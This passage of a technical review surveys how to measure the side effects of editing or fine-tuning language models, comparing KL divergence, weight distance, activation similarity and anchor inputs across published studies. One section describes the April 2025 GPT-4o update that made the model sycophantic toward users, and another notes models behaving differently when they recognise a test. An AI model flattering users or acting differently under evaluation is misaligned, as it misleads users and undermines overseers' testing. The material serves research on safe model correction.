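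Their main subject is locality, and they argue that the usual tests measure it badly. Those tests compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset, not with the model's own answer before the edit. Strict accuracy requires every token of the reference answer to be the model's top choice. Token accuracy gives the model the earlier tokens of the reference answer and scores each next token separately. A third test checks only whether the reference answer is still more probable than the new answer introduced by the edit.

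Liu and colleagues tested how well the reference answers represent what a model believed by putting 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used dataset, to the unedited Llama model. Another language model judged that only about 33% of the replies agreed with the reference. Strict accuracy on those replies was 0.5%, because a correct reply rarely matches the reference word for word. Token accuracy was 40.6% where the model agreed with the reference and 37.6% where it didn't, so it barely depends on whether the model knows the answer. Once a model has seen "Massachusetts", it can often guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

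Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model's outputs with the original model's. At the end of each question, they compute the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, or the overlap between their most likely tokens. They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT at five strengths of its locality penalty, λ. A weaker penalty lets the edits disturb more of the model. The table shows the results on ZsRE.

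| λ | Strict accuracy (%) | Token accuracy (%) | KL from original | Same top token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.2 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.6 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 3.6 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 5.2 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 4.6 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 4.8 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

Every edited model scores better on the standard tests of preservation than the unedited model does, but KL divergence and the top-token comparison change steadily in the expected direction. On a second dataset, the share of questions with the same top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1% as the penalty weakened, while strict accuracy stayed between 22% and 24%.

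The choice of test also affects which editing method looks best. Liu and colleagues used each test to rank ten methods on both datasets, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.28 and −0.09 for the standard tests, 0.75 for KL and 0.97 for the top-token comparison. AlphaEdit and MEMIT looked about equally local by the standard tests, but AlphaEdit kept the same top token on 32.6% of ZsRE questions and MEMIT on 46.0%.

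The standard tests failed because they compared the model with the wrong thing, not because they measured behavior. The share of questions with a different top token also measures behavior. It is a flip rate on the first token of the answer, and it did as well as KL or better.

A weakness of the proposed test is that it counts a model as having flipped even if it only switches from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT", because the first token changes. The steady trend in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. MEMIT's penalty limits changes in a layer's output, so it isn't surprising that a comparison with the original model's outputs tracks the penalty. Showing that the comparison tracks harm to users would require a judge who can tell a changed answer from a reworded one.

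### Damage close to the edit

Behavioral tests can also miss damage if their questions are worded too differently from the edit. If an edit changes the answer to "Where does Watts Humphrey work?", the questions most at risk may be ones with nearly the same wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this with AlphaEdit in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. For each edit, they wrote prompts about other people or things, whose answers should not have changed. Some prompts were worded like the edit and others quite differently.

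The top token changed on 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the others. One of the edit's target words was also about twice as likely to appear among the model's 50 most likely tokens when the wording was similar (8.5% against 4.3%). Similar wording added to the damage, but most of the damage occurred even without it. Total variation was 0.565 on the similarly worded prompts and 0.499 on the others, almost exactly the flip rates. Felicio's rule therefore held for at least one kind of edit, even though it came from compressed models.

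Hakimi and colleagues ran three tests for side effects, each further removed from the suppressed passage. The first used other contexts that called for the same words as the passage, where the unedited model had chosen the right word. The second measured KL on random text, and the third measured accuracy on general benchmarks. Their method, limited to five small weight updates per passage, damaged 19.3% of the predictions in the first test, while benchmark scores moved by less than 0.4 points. Allowing 20 updates raised the damage in the first test to 53.3%. A competing method, REVS, damaged only 4.1% but left more of the passages recoverable (32.0% against 24.5%). A developer who checked only the benchmarks would have seen almost no harm from the more aggressive edits.

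The broad tests did show damage once edits accumulated. At the five-update limit, benchmark accuracy had fallen by at most 2.2 points after 50 edits and by 7 to 15 points after 100. Depending on their order, the same 100 edits raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, which started at 16.6, by as little as 1.5 or as much as 108. Passing a behavioral test after one correction is therefore weak evidence that the model can be corrected again without damage.

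### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

An update can do well on behavioral tests and still make behavior worse if none of the tests measures the change. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, feedback from the small number of users who tried the new model suggested that they liked it.

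Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI hadn't told them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests tracked it. The company released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test used the model's replies to real users, which is about as close to observed behavior as a developer can get. But it measured approval, and people often approve of a model that agrees with them. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' preference for agreement could therefore have helped cause the sycophancy and made it harder to detect in the test.

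OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. That night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began moving all users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't explain in detail why it chose a full rollback over a narrower correction, but the circumstances favored a rollback. Several changes that had each looked beneficial seemed to have caused the fault in combination, and the company was still working out how. It had no launch test that could confirm a new correction had worked, whereas the previous version had already been in use. Rolling back meant losing the update's intended improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data.

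A KL comparison with the previous version might have shown a large change, but it would also show one after any update meant to alter a model's personality. Someone would still have had to read the replies and decide that the change was bad.

### Behavior too rare for the test set

OpenAI has since developed a test that depends less on guessing what might go wrong. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write one instead. Automated graders count undesired behavior, both known and new. Across several GPT-5 releases, the typical estimate differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

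The method suits corrections well because the original model's replies are already in the logs. It also reduces the risk that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all the items in some traditional test sets.

The simulation can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and smaller tests have much higher limits. If a failure has probability p on each input, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

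**p = 3/n.**

A developer who finds no failures in 1,000 tests can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. When the GPT-4o update came out, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had sent one message a week, a 0.3% failure rate would have meant 1.5 million failures a week.

Many safety tests are smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean results, while the largest of the eight test suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts. The calculation assumes independent prompts drawn from the inputs that matter, so a thousand rewordings of 20 situations may reveal little more than the original 20.

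Researchers can reach rarer behavior by searching for it in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme replies, generate similar prompts whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach behavior with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 queries, they estimate how often models produce extremely long replies. But these estimates apply only to their artificial distribution of prompts, built from random combinations of tokens, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

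Output probabilities can help here too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a harmful behavior, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases, so they can forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous reply will look safe in almost any practical number of samples. A developer who wants to know whether a correction has raised that chance to one in a thousand will learn more from the probability than from a handful of replies.

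## Which measure predicts the loss of other abilities

Each of the four measures has a reasonable argument behind it, so we need experiments to show which one best tracks the loss of other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained many copies of a model in different ways, measured how far each copy moved, and compared how well the measures matched the abilities lost. Like most of the work described here, their experiments teach models new tasks or facts rather than removing flaws, so they apply to corrections only by analogy.

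### Supervised fine-tuning and RL on the same tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues began by comparing supervised fine-tuning with RL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open language model, on math problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained dozens of copies, some with each method, and varied settings such as the learning rate. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and the robot models on opening and closing drawers.

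The copies trained with RL learned the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised copies that did equally well on the new task lost much more, especially in math, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the old tasks. On the chemistry questions, supervised fine-tuning produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. It trains on the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. A version of RL that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL, while a method that trained the model on right and wrong answers written by other models gave results like those of supervised fine-tuning. So the amount of forgetting depended on whether the model wrote the answers itself. The two methods that used the model's own answers also reached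 the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

### Nine measures on a small network

Training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small testbed called ParityMNIST. The network's input is a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity is a correct answer. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different output distributions are therefore equally accurate, just as many different replies to a chatbot user can be equally good. The researchers first trained a three-layer network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. This gave about 500 models for each training method, counting checkpoints saved during training.

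For each measure, a fitted quadratic curve predicts forgetting from the size of the change. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. The first four measures compare output probabilities on digits, the new task.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
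| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL, but both predicted it far better than any measure computed from weights or activations. Some networks' weights changed a lot without any forgetting, while other networks forgot a lot after a small change. The result for Fisher weighting is especially disappointing because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the clothing pictures from the old task, which gave that measure information KL lacked. Fisher weighting approximates KL only for small changes, and these changes may have been too large.

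A good fit doesn't show that KL causes forgetting, so the researchers also changed KL directly through the choice of training labels. For each image, they drew labels from the fully accurate distribution closest to the original network's output. (They define "closest" by forward KL, which is strictly infinite here because the original network gives wrong labels some probability. Minimizing the finite part gives the original distribution restricted to correct labels, as rejection sampling does.) Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, while fine-tuning on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, caused much more. Only the labels differed between the supervised runs, so this is the best evidence that keeping KL small reduces forgetting.

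### Whether the KL result holds in language models

Forward KL fit less well in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The ranking in the table comes entirely from the small network, so it is weak evidence about how the other measures would compare in a language model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers some support for KL. In its experiments, safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuned models moved further from their base models in KL, although larger models lost less.

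Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. Across 18 runs on two small models, forward KL had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting. This is equivalent to an R² of 0.27, compared with 0.71, although the 0.71 came from a quadratic curve, which has more freedom to fit the data than a straight line.

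RL had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. KL was much less useful for choosing between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the model's own answers and one on a larger model's. In four of the six combinations, the kind with the larger KL caused less forgetting. On the knowledge questions, for example, the Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks with a KL of 3.0 and 11.9 points with a KL of 9.2.

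KL values also weren't comparable across tasks. RL on the arithmetic puzzles gave the Llama model a KL of 71 and no forgetting, while the Qwen model had lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0. Whole-reply KL adds up over tokens, so tasks with longer replies tend to have larger values. Using the logarithm of KL reduces the effect of such differences but raises the correlation only to 0.62. A KL limit that was safe for one correction therefore may not be safe for another.

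*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the claim on models that learned new facts from 5,000 synthetic news articles and 3,226 biomedical documents. It measured the average KL per token on the training data. The table shows how KL correlated with forgetting on two abilities.

| Training documents | Model | Instruction following | Math |
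|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| News | Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Biomedical | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four biomedical correlations are negative, meaning that models with a larger KL tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The biomedical documents also generally caused less forgetting, which left less for any measure to predict. These results don't confirm the KL claim, but they are too weak to refute it.

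The argument for KL has a more basic gap. Pinsker's inequality and the limit that *TMS* (2026) proves for average test scores both cover only the inputs on which the developer measured KL. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the *new* task, so neither result explains why it would predict changes on old tasks, and they acknowledge that they don't know why it does. Both results also give only upper limits, so damage is possible but not certain when KL is large.

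### Measures taken inside the network

Activation distance did badly on ParityMNIST, but there are less crude ways to compare activations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how much a network's pattern of similarities between inputs has changed. It equals 1 when the pattern is the same, even if the activations have all rotated together or grown by the same factor.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, tested how well CKA predicts forgetting in the image model CLIP. Xia fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images or pet photographs, using full fine-tuning or LoRA at four learning rates, then measured how much of its original accuracy remained on a general set of photographs. Across 48 runs, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.96 with retained accuracy, compared with −0.92 for the change in CLIP's final output vectors and −0.84 for weight change. The three measures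 ranked in the same order on two further datasets. Computing CKA required only a few hundred unlabeled images from the new task.

The difference between CKA and weight change was not statistically significant. Larger learning rates also increased both internal change and forgetting, so any reasonable measure of change would have predicted forgetting fairly well. But choosing a run by weight change could still lead to a bad choice. On a dataset of textures, the run with the smallest weight change among those with nearly the best accuracy kept 23% of the old accuracy, while another run kept 86%.

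Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model. They compared its activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a variant of CKA based only on each paragraph's nearest neighbors. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, at about the same accuracy on the new task. Activations may therefore predict forgetting better than the distances in their table suggest.

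In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either RL or supervised fine-tuning. They described each circuit as a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To find the circuit, they altered a question, for example by swapping the molecule it asked about, and searched for a small set of heads whose activations, when copied into the model's run on the original question, would produce the altered question's answer. The original model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. The circuit found after RL contained about 68% of those 297, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

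RL also forgot less, even though its KL from the original model was larger. The KL account predicts the opposite, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The study measured KL on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about KL on the new one. The RL run also continued from the supervised model, so RL would have had to restore heads that supervised training had dropped. The overlaps are also less impressive when compared with chance. The circuit found after supervised fine-tuning had about 265 heads, and a random set of that size would contain 46% of the original circuit. For the circuit found after RL, the figure would be 51%. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much the results vary without any training. The study covers only the attention heads of one model, so it gives an interesting but weak reason to doubt that KL is enough.

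### Why a small weight change can still cause spillover

Weight distance ignores direction, which seems to matter a great deal in language models. *MixSD* (2026) compares two possible predictors of forgetting in Qwen3 models of three sizes that were taught invented facts, using about 40 checkpoints per size. The first predictor is the squared length of the weight change, and the second is the average Fisher information along the direction of the change, divided by the average over all directions. A ratio above 1 means the weights moved in directions more sensitive than average. In the two-weight example, with the two mean squares in place of the Fisher values, this ratio is 1 for the smallest weight change and 0.02 for the smallest functional change.

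| Model size | Correlation of forgetting with squared length | Correlation of forgetting with direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 4 billion | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 8 billion | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The Fisher estimates used examples from the same benchmarks that measured forgetting, which gave the second predictor an advantage. A developer who doesn't know which abilities are at risk wouldn't have that advantage.

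Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a result in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that explains why length alone is a poor predictor of the loss of other abilities. They study why training on a few examples causes spillover, as in *emergent misalignment*, where narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly.

The gradient of the model's output on a training example measures how a small change in each weight would affect that output. Gradient descent on squared error updates the weights by adding multiples of these gradients. If training is short, the total change in the weights stays close to the space spanned by the gradients at the original weights. Awasthi and colleagues call this space the *fine-tuning tangent space*.

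*Tangent-space overlap*, written γ, describes how much moving within that space affects off-target outputs. Its square, γ², is the smallest mean squared change in those outputs that a step of length 1 in the space can cause, treating the model as linear. If γ is above zero, every direction available to the training examples changes the off-target outputs.

In a linear model, where the output is w·x and the gradient is simply x, the argument takes four steps:

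1. Let rᵢ be the error on training input xᵢ. Fitting the examples requires Δ·xᵢ = −rᵢ for all of them.
2. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix, and let σ be the most that this matrix can stretch a vector. Then Δ must have a length of at least ‖r‖/σ, where r is the list of errors.
3. Gradient descent keeps Δ in the tangent space, so the mean squared off-target change is at least γ²‖Δ‖².
4. Combining the last two steps, **mean squared off-target change ≥ γ²‖r‖²/σ².**

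The two-weight example has one target input, (1, 1), so the tangent space is the line through it. A step of length 1 along that line changes off-target scores by a mean square of 0.505, which is γ². The error is 1 and σ² is 2, so the bound is 0.2525. The smallest weight change produced exactly this much off-target change, while the smallest functional change produced only 0.0099. The smallest functional change could go below the bound because it is not a multiple of (1, 1). For the same reason, gradient descent on the target input alone would never find it, and finding it required information about the off-target inputs.

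The general theorem gives the same lower bound for nonlinear models, multiplied by a constant, with σ now computed from the gradients. It has several assumptions:

- Training minimizes squared error by gradient descent with small steps and ends up fitting the examples.
- The gradients at the training examples are linearly independent, so no example's gradient is a combination of the others'.
- The gradients change smoothly as the weights move away from their original values.
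- The initial errors are small enough, relative to the other quantities, for the weights to stay close to where they started.

The proof has to show that nonlinearity can't cancel the spillover. The part of the weight change outside the tangent space and the error from treating the model as linear are both at most proportional to the square of the initial error. The main effect is proportional to the initial error itself, so it dominates when the initial error is small.

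Keeping the weight change small therefore doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem assumes small changes. Penalizing weight distance more heavily shortens Δ but doesn't necessarily change its direction. In the two-weight example, the penalty on squared length lowers the off-target change from 0.2525 to 0.11, but only because it leaves a third of the error uncorrected.

This argument is consistent with the earlier one that small weight changes limit how far outputs can move. The earlier argument sets a maximum, and this one sets a minimum relative to the size of the correction.

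The lower bound gets weaker as the training set grows. γ depends on the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, and more examples add more directions. If any direction has no off-target effect, γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, although the correction may still cause a lot of spillover. The bound is most informative for corrections made with only a few examples.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, using linear models, two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer. They changed the labels of a few examples from one group of inputs and measured how much the outputs changed on another group. Each group lay near its own six-dimensional subspace, and they varied how many dimensions the two subspaces shared. With 32 training examples, the mean squared change in the attention model's outputs on the second group rose from 0.006 when the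 subspaces shared no dimensions to 0.149 when they shared all six. An L2 penalty greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but outputs on the second group still changed a lot when the overlap was large.

These are very simple models, and language models train on a different loss. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming the explanation in real language models will take more detailed experiments. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a small weight change as proof of a local correction, but it is much weaker evidence that spillover in any particular language model has this cause.

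### Predicting damage and preventing it

A measure can predict forgetting well even if penalizing it does little to prevent forgetting. For example, a high learning rate can raise both KL divergence and forgetting.

Experiments that add or remove a KL penalty give mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran RL with and without one and found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports no large drop in performance without the penalty. The penalty may have had little effect in the other cases because RL on the model's own answers already keeps KL small.

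A penalty has more room to help in supervised fine-tuning, but Padmanabhan and colleagues found that it helped unreliably. After training on the news articles, Qwen 2.5 7B's math score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without a penalty and to 27.6 with one. On the 3-billion-parameter version, the penalty kept the score at 36.2, close to the original 37.2, but the model learned less of the news. Llama 3.1 8B followed instructions slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

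A developer should measure the KL of the finished model and not rely on the KL of the training target, because a model trained on a target close to the original can still forget much more than one trained with RL. In one of their supervised methods, Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the original model and kept only the correct ones. This is roughly rejection sampling, so the target was nearly the smallest KL change that would make the model always correct. But after two passes through this fixed set, the trained models' KL was 7 to 26 times larger than with RL, and they forgot much more. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass, the models forgot little or nothing.

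Training on the model's own answers currently looks like the more dependable way to prevent forgetting, but it can fail. *CFA* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model lost 25 to 39 points on its worst-affected benchmark after unregularized RL on medical questions or puzzles, but almost nothing after unregularized RL on navigation. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that RL on robot models avoided forgetting only with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

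For a developer comparing several versions of the same correction, KL on the target inputs is a warning sign of lost abilities that takes little compute to measure. It distinguishes RL from supervised fine-tuning fairly consistently, but it is less reliable for choosing between supervised runs. Weight distance is a poor way to compare corrections made by different methods, although weighting it by sensitivity helps when the developer knows which abilities to protect. Similarity of internal features looks promising, but most of the evidence for it comes from a single image model.

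Nearly all of these studies define forgetting as a drop in benchmark scores, so they use behavior to judge the other measures. They don't test whether behavioral distance on one set of questions predicts behavioral distance on another. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to abilities that the model had gained late in its development, when its makers trained it to follow instructions and reason. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from that training and the loss from fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models, and 0.56 for a fourth. Comparing a model's scores before and after that late training can therefore help a developer decide which abilities to test, which a single number for the size of a change can't do.

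## On which inputs the change should be measured

Every measure discussed so far except plain weight distance needs a set of inputs. A correction already has one such set, the prompts it trains on. People disagree about whether limiting the model's change on those prompts does much to preserve its behavior on other inputs.

Some results suggest that keeping the change small on the inputs being trained on also limits change elsewhere. Jeong and colleagues penalized changes only on the prompts they were editing and still preserved much of the model's other behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on a new task predicted how much a model forgot of old ones. But no theorem establishes this link in general.

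Developers can draw anchor inputs from four places:

- The correction's own prompts need no extra work, but they are narrow, and many of them are prompts on which the answer should change.
- Examples stored from earlier training represent what the model learned, but privacy rules can prevent even the model's maker from keeping them.
- Curated prompts cover the general abilities that somebody thought worth protecting, and may miss others.
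- Random tokens cost nothing and represent no ability at all, which makes them look like a strange choice.

### KL on the current task and on earlier tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the usual KL penalty compares the two models on the wrong inputs. They also suspect that RL seems to cause little forgetting partly because the tests were old. One earlier study used datasets released two to seven years before the model it tested, so the model's original training data may have included similar questions, and abilities learned from those could be easier to keep.

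Luo and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called MRCL from five sets of image questions released in 2025, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They looked for tasks on which the untrained model scored poorly and gave the correct answers low probability. Then they trained Qwen3-VL, an open family of vision-language models (which take images as well as text), on the five tasks in sequence. The table shows average accuracy across the five tasks, measured just after the model learned each one and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method.

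| Training method | 2 billion parameters: after each task | At the end | 4 billion parameters: after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 67.3 |

The KL penalty used only the current task's prompts, and the models still forgot. With the penalty, the drop in accuracy between the two measurements shrank from 11.6 to 6.5 points in the smaller model and from 10.9 to 6.5 in the larger one. But the smaller model learned so much less with the penalty that it finished less accurate than without it. These results are more favorable to the penalty than Luo and colleagues' conclusion that it fails to reduce forgetting and makes learning harder.

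They also prove a bound that uses KL on the old task. Let B be the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H the length of a reply in tokens. Let K be the average forward KL per token, measured on the old model's replies to old-task prompts. Then

**loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · K / 2).**

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, with H times K as the whole-reply KL, to bound the total variation. The average reward can change by at most B times the total variation.

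The bound is very loose for long replies. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K is 0.001 nats. Accuracy can then fall by at most 2 points for a one-token answer, 22 for a 100-token reply, and 71 for a 1,000-token reply. At 2,000 tokens the limit reaches 100 points, so the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 points at that length, a developer would have to keep K below 0.0000025 nats. Real losses can be far smaller than the bound allows, because many changes in wording don't change the final answer. The bound is a good reason to measure KL on the old tasks, but it doesn't give a usable limit on how much KL to accept.

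### Protecting the weights that moved before

Developers often no longer have the old prompts, so Luo and colleagues look for a substitute for old-task KL that needs no data. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), starts from the same Fisher approximation as EWC but replaces the estimated Fisher values with the distance each weight moved while the model learned an earlier task. RL updates use the derivatives whose squares make up the Fisher information, so weights with high Fisher values should tend to move further. The match is rough because a weight's movement also depends on how its derivatives correlate with the reward.

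CPO has three steps:

1. After each task, rank the weights within each matrix by how far they moved.
2. Add the top 2.5% to a protected set (10% in the 2-billion-parameter model).
3. During the next task, add a penalty proportional to the average absolute movement of the protected weights.

Both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty matter. In the 4-billion-parameter model, protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO's 55.9%. Penalizing squared movement gave 57.4%, because many protected weights each drifted a little. Penalizing absolute movement kept most of them almost still and gave 67.3%.

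The protected set is empty during the first task, so a developer making a single correction needs a copy of the model from before some earlier stage of training, to see which weights that stage moved. Makers of open models often publish both the base model and the finished one, and the difference between them might work for this purpose, though Luo and colleagues did not test it. That difference would at least point to the abilities gained late in development, which Padmanabhan and colleagues found to be the most fragile.

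### Averages that hide a loss

CPO also seemed to preserve general abilities on average, though some individual scores fell. After the 4-billion-parameter model learned all five tasks, its average score across eleven outside benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3, but its score on questions about real-world scenes fell from 68.2 to 49.4. The 2-billion-parameter model's average stayed at about 50, while its score on counting objects in pictures fell from 83.3 to 65.4.

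*CFA* proposes the *worst-k curve* to make such losses visible. For each benchmark, the developer computes the relative change in score, then sorts the changes from worst to best. The curve's value at k is the average of the k worst changes. At k = 1 this is the change on the most damaged benchmark, and when k equals the number of benchmarks it is the ordinary average.

In one run, GRPO trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on navigation. Performance changed by −40.5% on the worst-hit benchmark, by an average of −21.3% on the worst three, and by an average of +0.4% on all ten. Anyone looking only at the overall average would have missed these losses. Of 68 runs that learned their new task well enough to compare, 20 had an average change better than −5% but lost more than 20% on at least one benchmark. The largest drop under plain GRPO, 67.4% on counting objects, did show up in the average,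 because scores on all ten benchmarks fell in that run, by about 36% on average.

Small values at k = 1 need some caution, because picking the worst of several noisy scores exaggerates the damage. Suppose training has changed nothing and each of ten measured changes has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The worst of the ten will still show a drop of about 8% on average.

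### Random tokens as anchors

Nobody knows in advance which ability a training run will damage, so a curated set of prompts can easily miss it. The alternative tested in *CFA* is *content-free anchoring*, which compares the models on strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Before training, the developer runs the original model once on 1,280 such strings, each 2,048 tokens long, and stores a summary of its predictions at every position. Training then adds the penalty

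**λ · average over positions of w · ‖m_new − m_original‖².**

Here m is the average embedding of the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities and scaled by a constant. (An embedding is the vector that represents a token in the model.) Moving probability q from one token to another counts as a change of q² times the squared distance between their embeddings, up to the same scaling. Replacing a word with a near-synonym should therefore count as a small change, whereas under KL every pair of tokens is equally different. The weight w is large where the original model divides its probability among a few candidates, and close to zero where it is almost certain or its probabilities are nearly uniform.

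It may seem odd that gibberish could protect a model's ability to count objects. But the outputs on gibberish depend on many of the same weights. The *transfer coefficient*, written κ, expresses how much protection carries over. For a small step u in the weights, let uᵀG_anchor u be the resulting change on the anchor inputs, and uᵀG_ability u the change on inputs that use some ability. Then

**κ = the largest value of (uᵀG_ability u) / (uᵀG_anchor u),**

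taken over the directions in which training moves the weights. If the average change on the anchors ends at ε, the change on the ability's inputs is at most about κ · ε, as long as the weights have not moved far. An infinite κ means that some movement alters the ability without altering any output on the anchors. No penalty on those anchors can prevent it, however large λ is.

In the two-weight example, the off-target inputs had mean squares of 1 and 0.01 on the two features. New users' inputs had mean squares of 1 and 1, so κ for the new users is the larger of 1/1 and 1/0.01, which is 100. The smallest functional change came close to this worst case, producing a mean squared change of 0.0099 on the anchors and 0.98 on the new inputs. Anchors that used both features equally would have had a κ of 1 for both new and old users. They would not need to resemble either group, because changing the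 weights in any direction would change the model's outputs on them.

Researchers tested this in a small experiment. They trained a three-layer network to recognize clothing, then used RL to teach it to tell odd digits from even ones. With no protection, its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. They tried a dozen ways of changing the optimizer or restricting how the weights moved, and the better ones kept accuracy at about 48 to 54%. An L2 penalty on weight distance kept it at only 18.1%, though a stronger penalty might have kept it higher while making the network worse at the new task. Penalizing output changes on stored clothing pictures kept it at 86.6%, and penalizing them on random noise kept it at 86.4%.

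### Results on vision-language models

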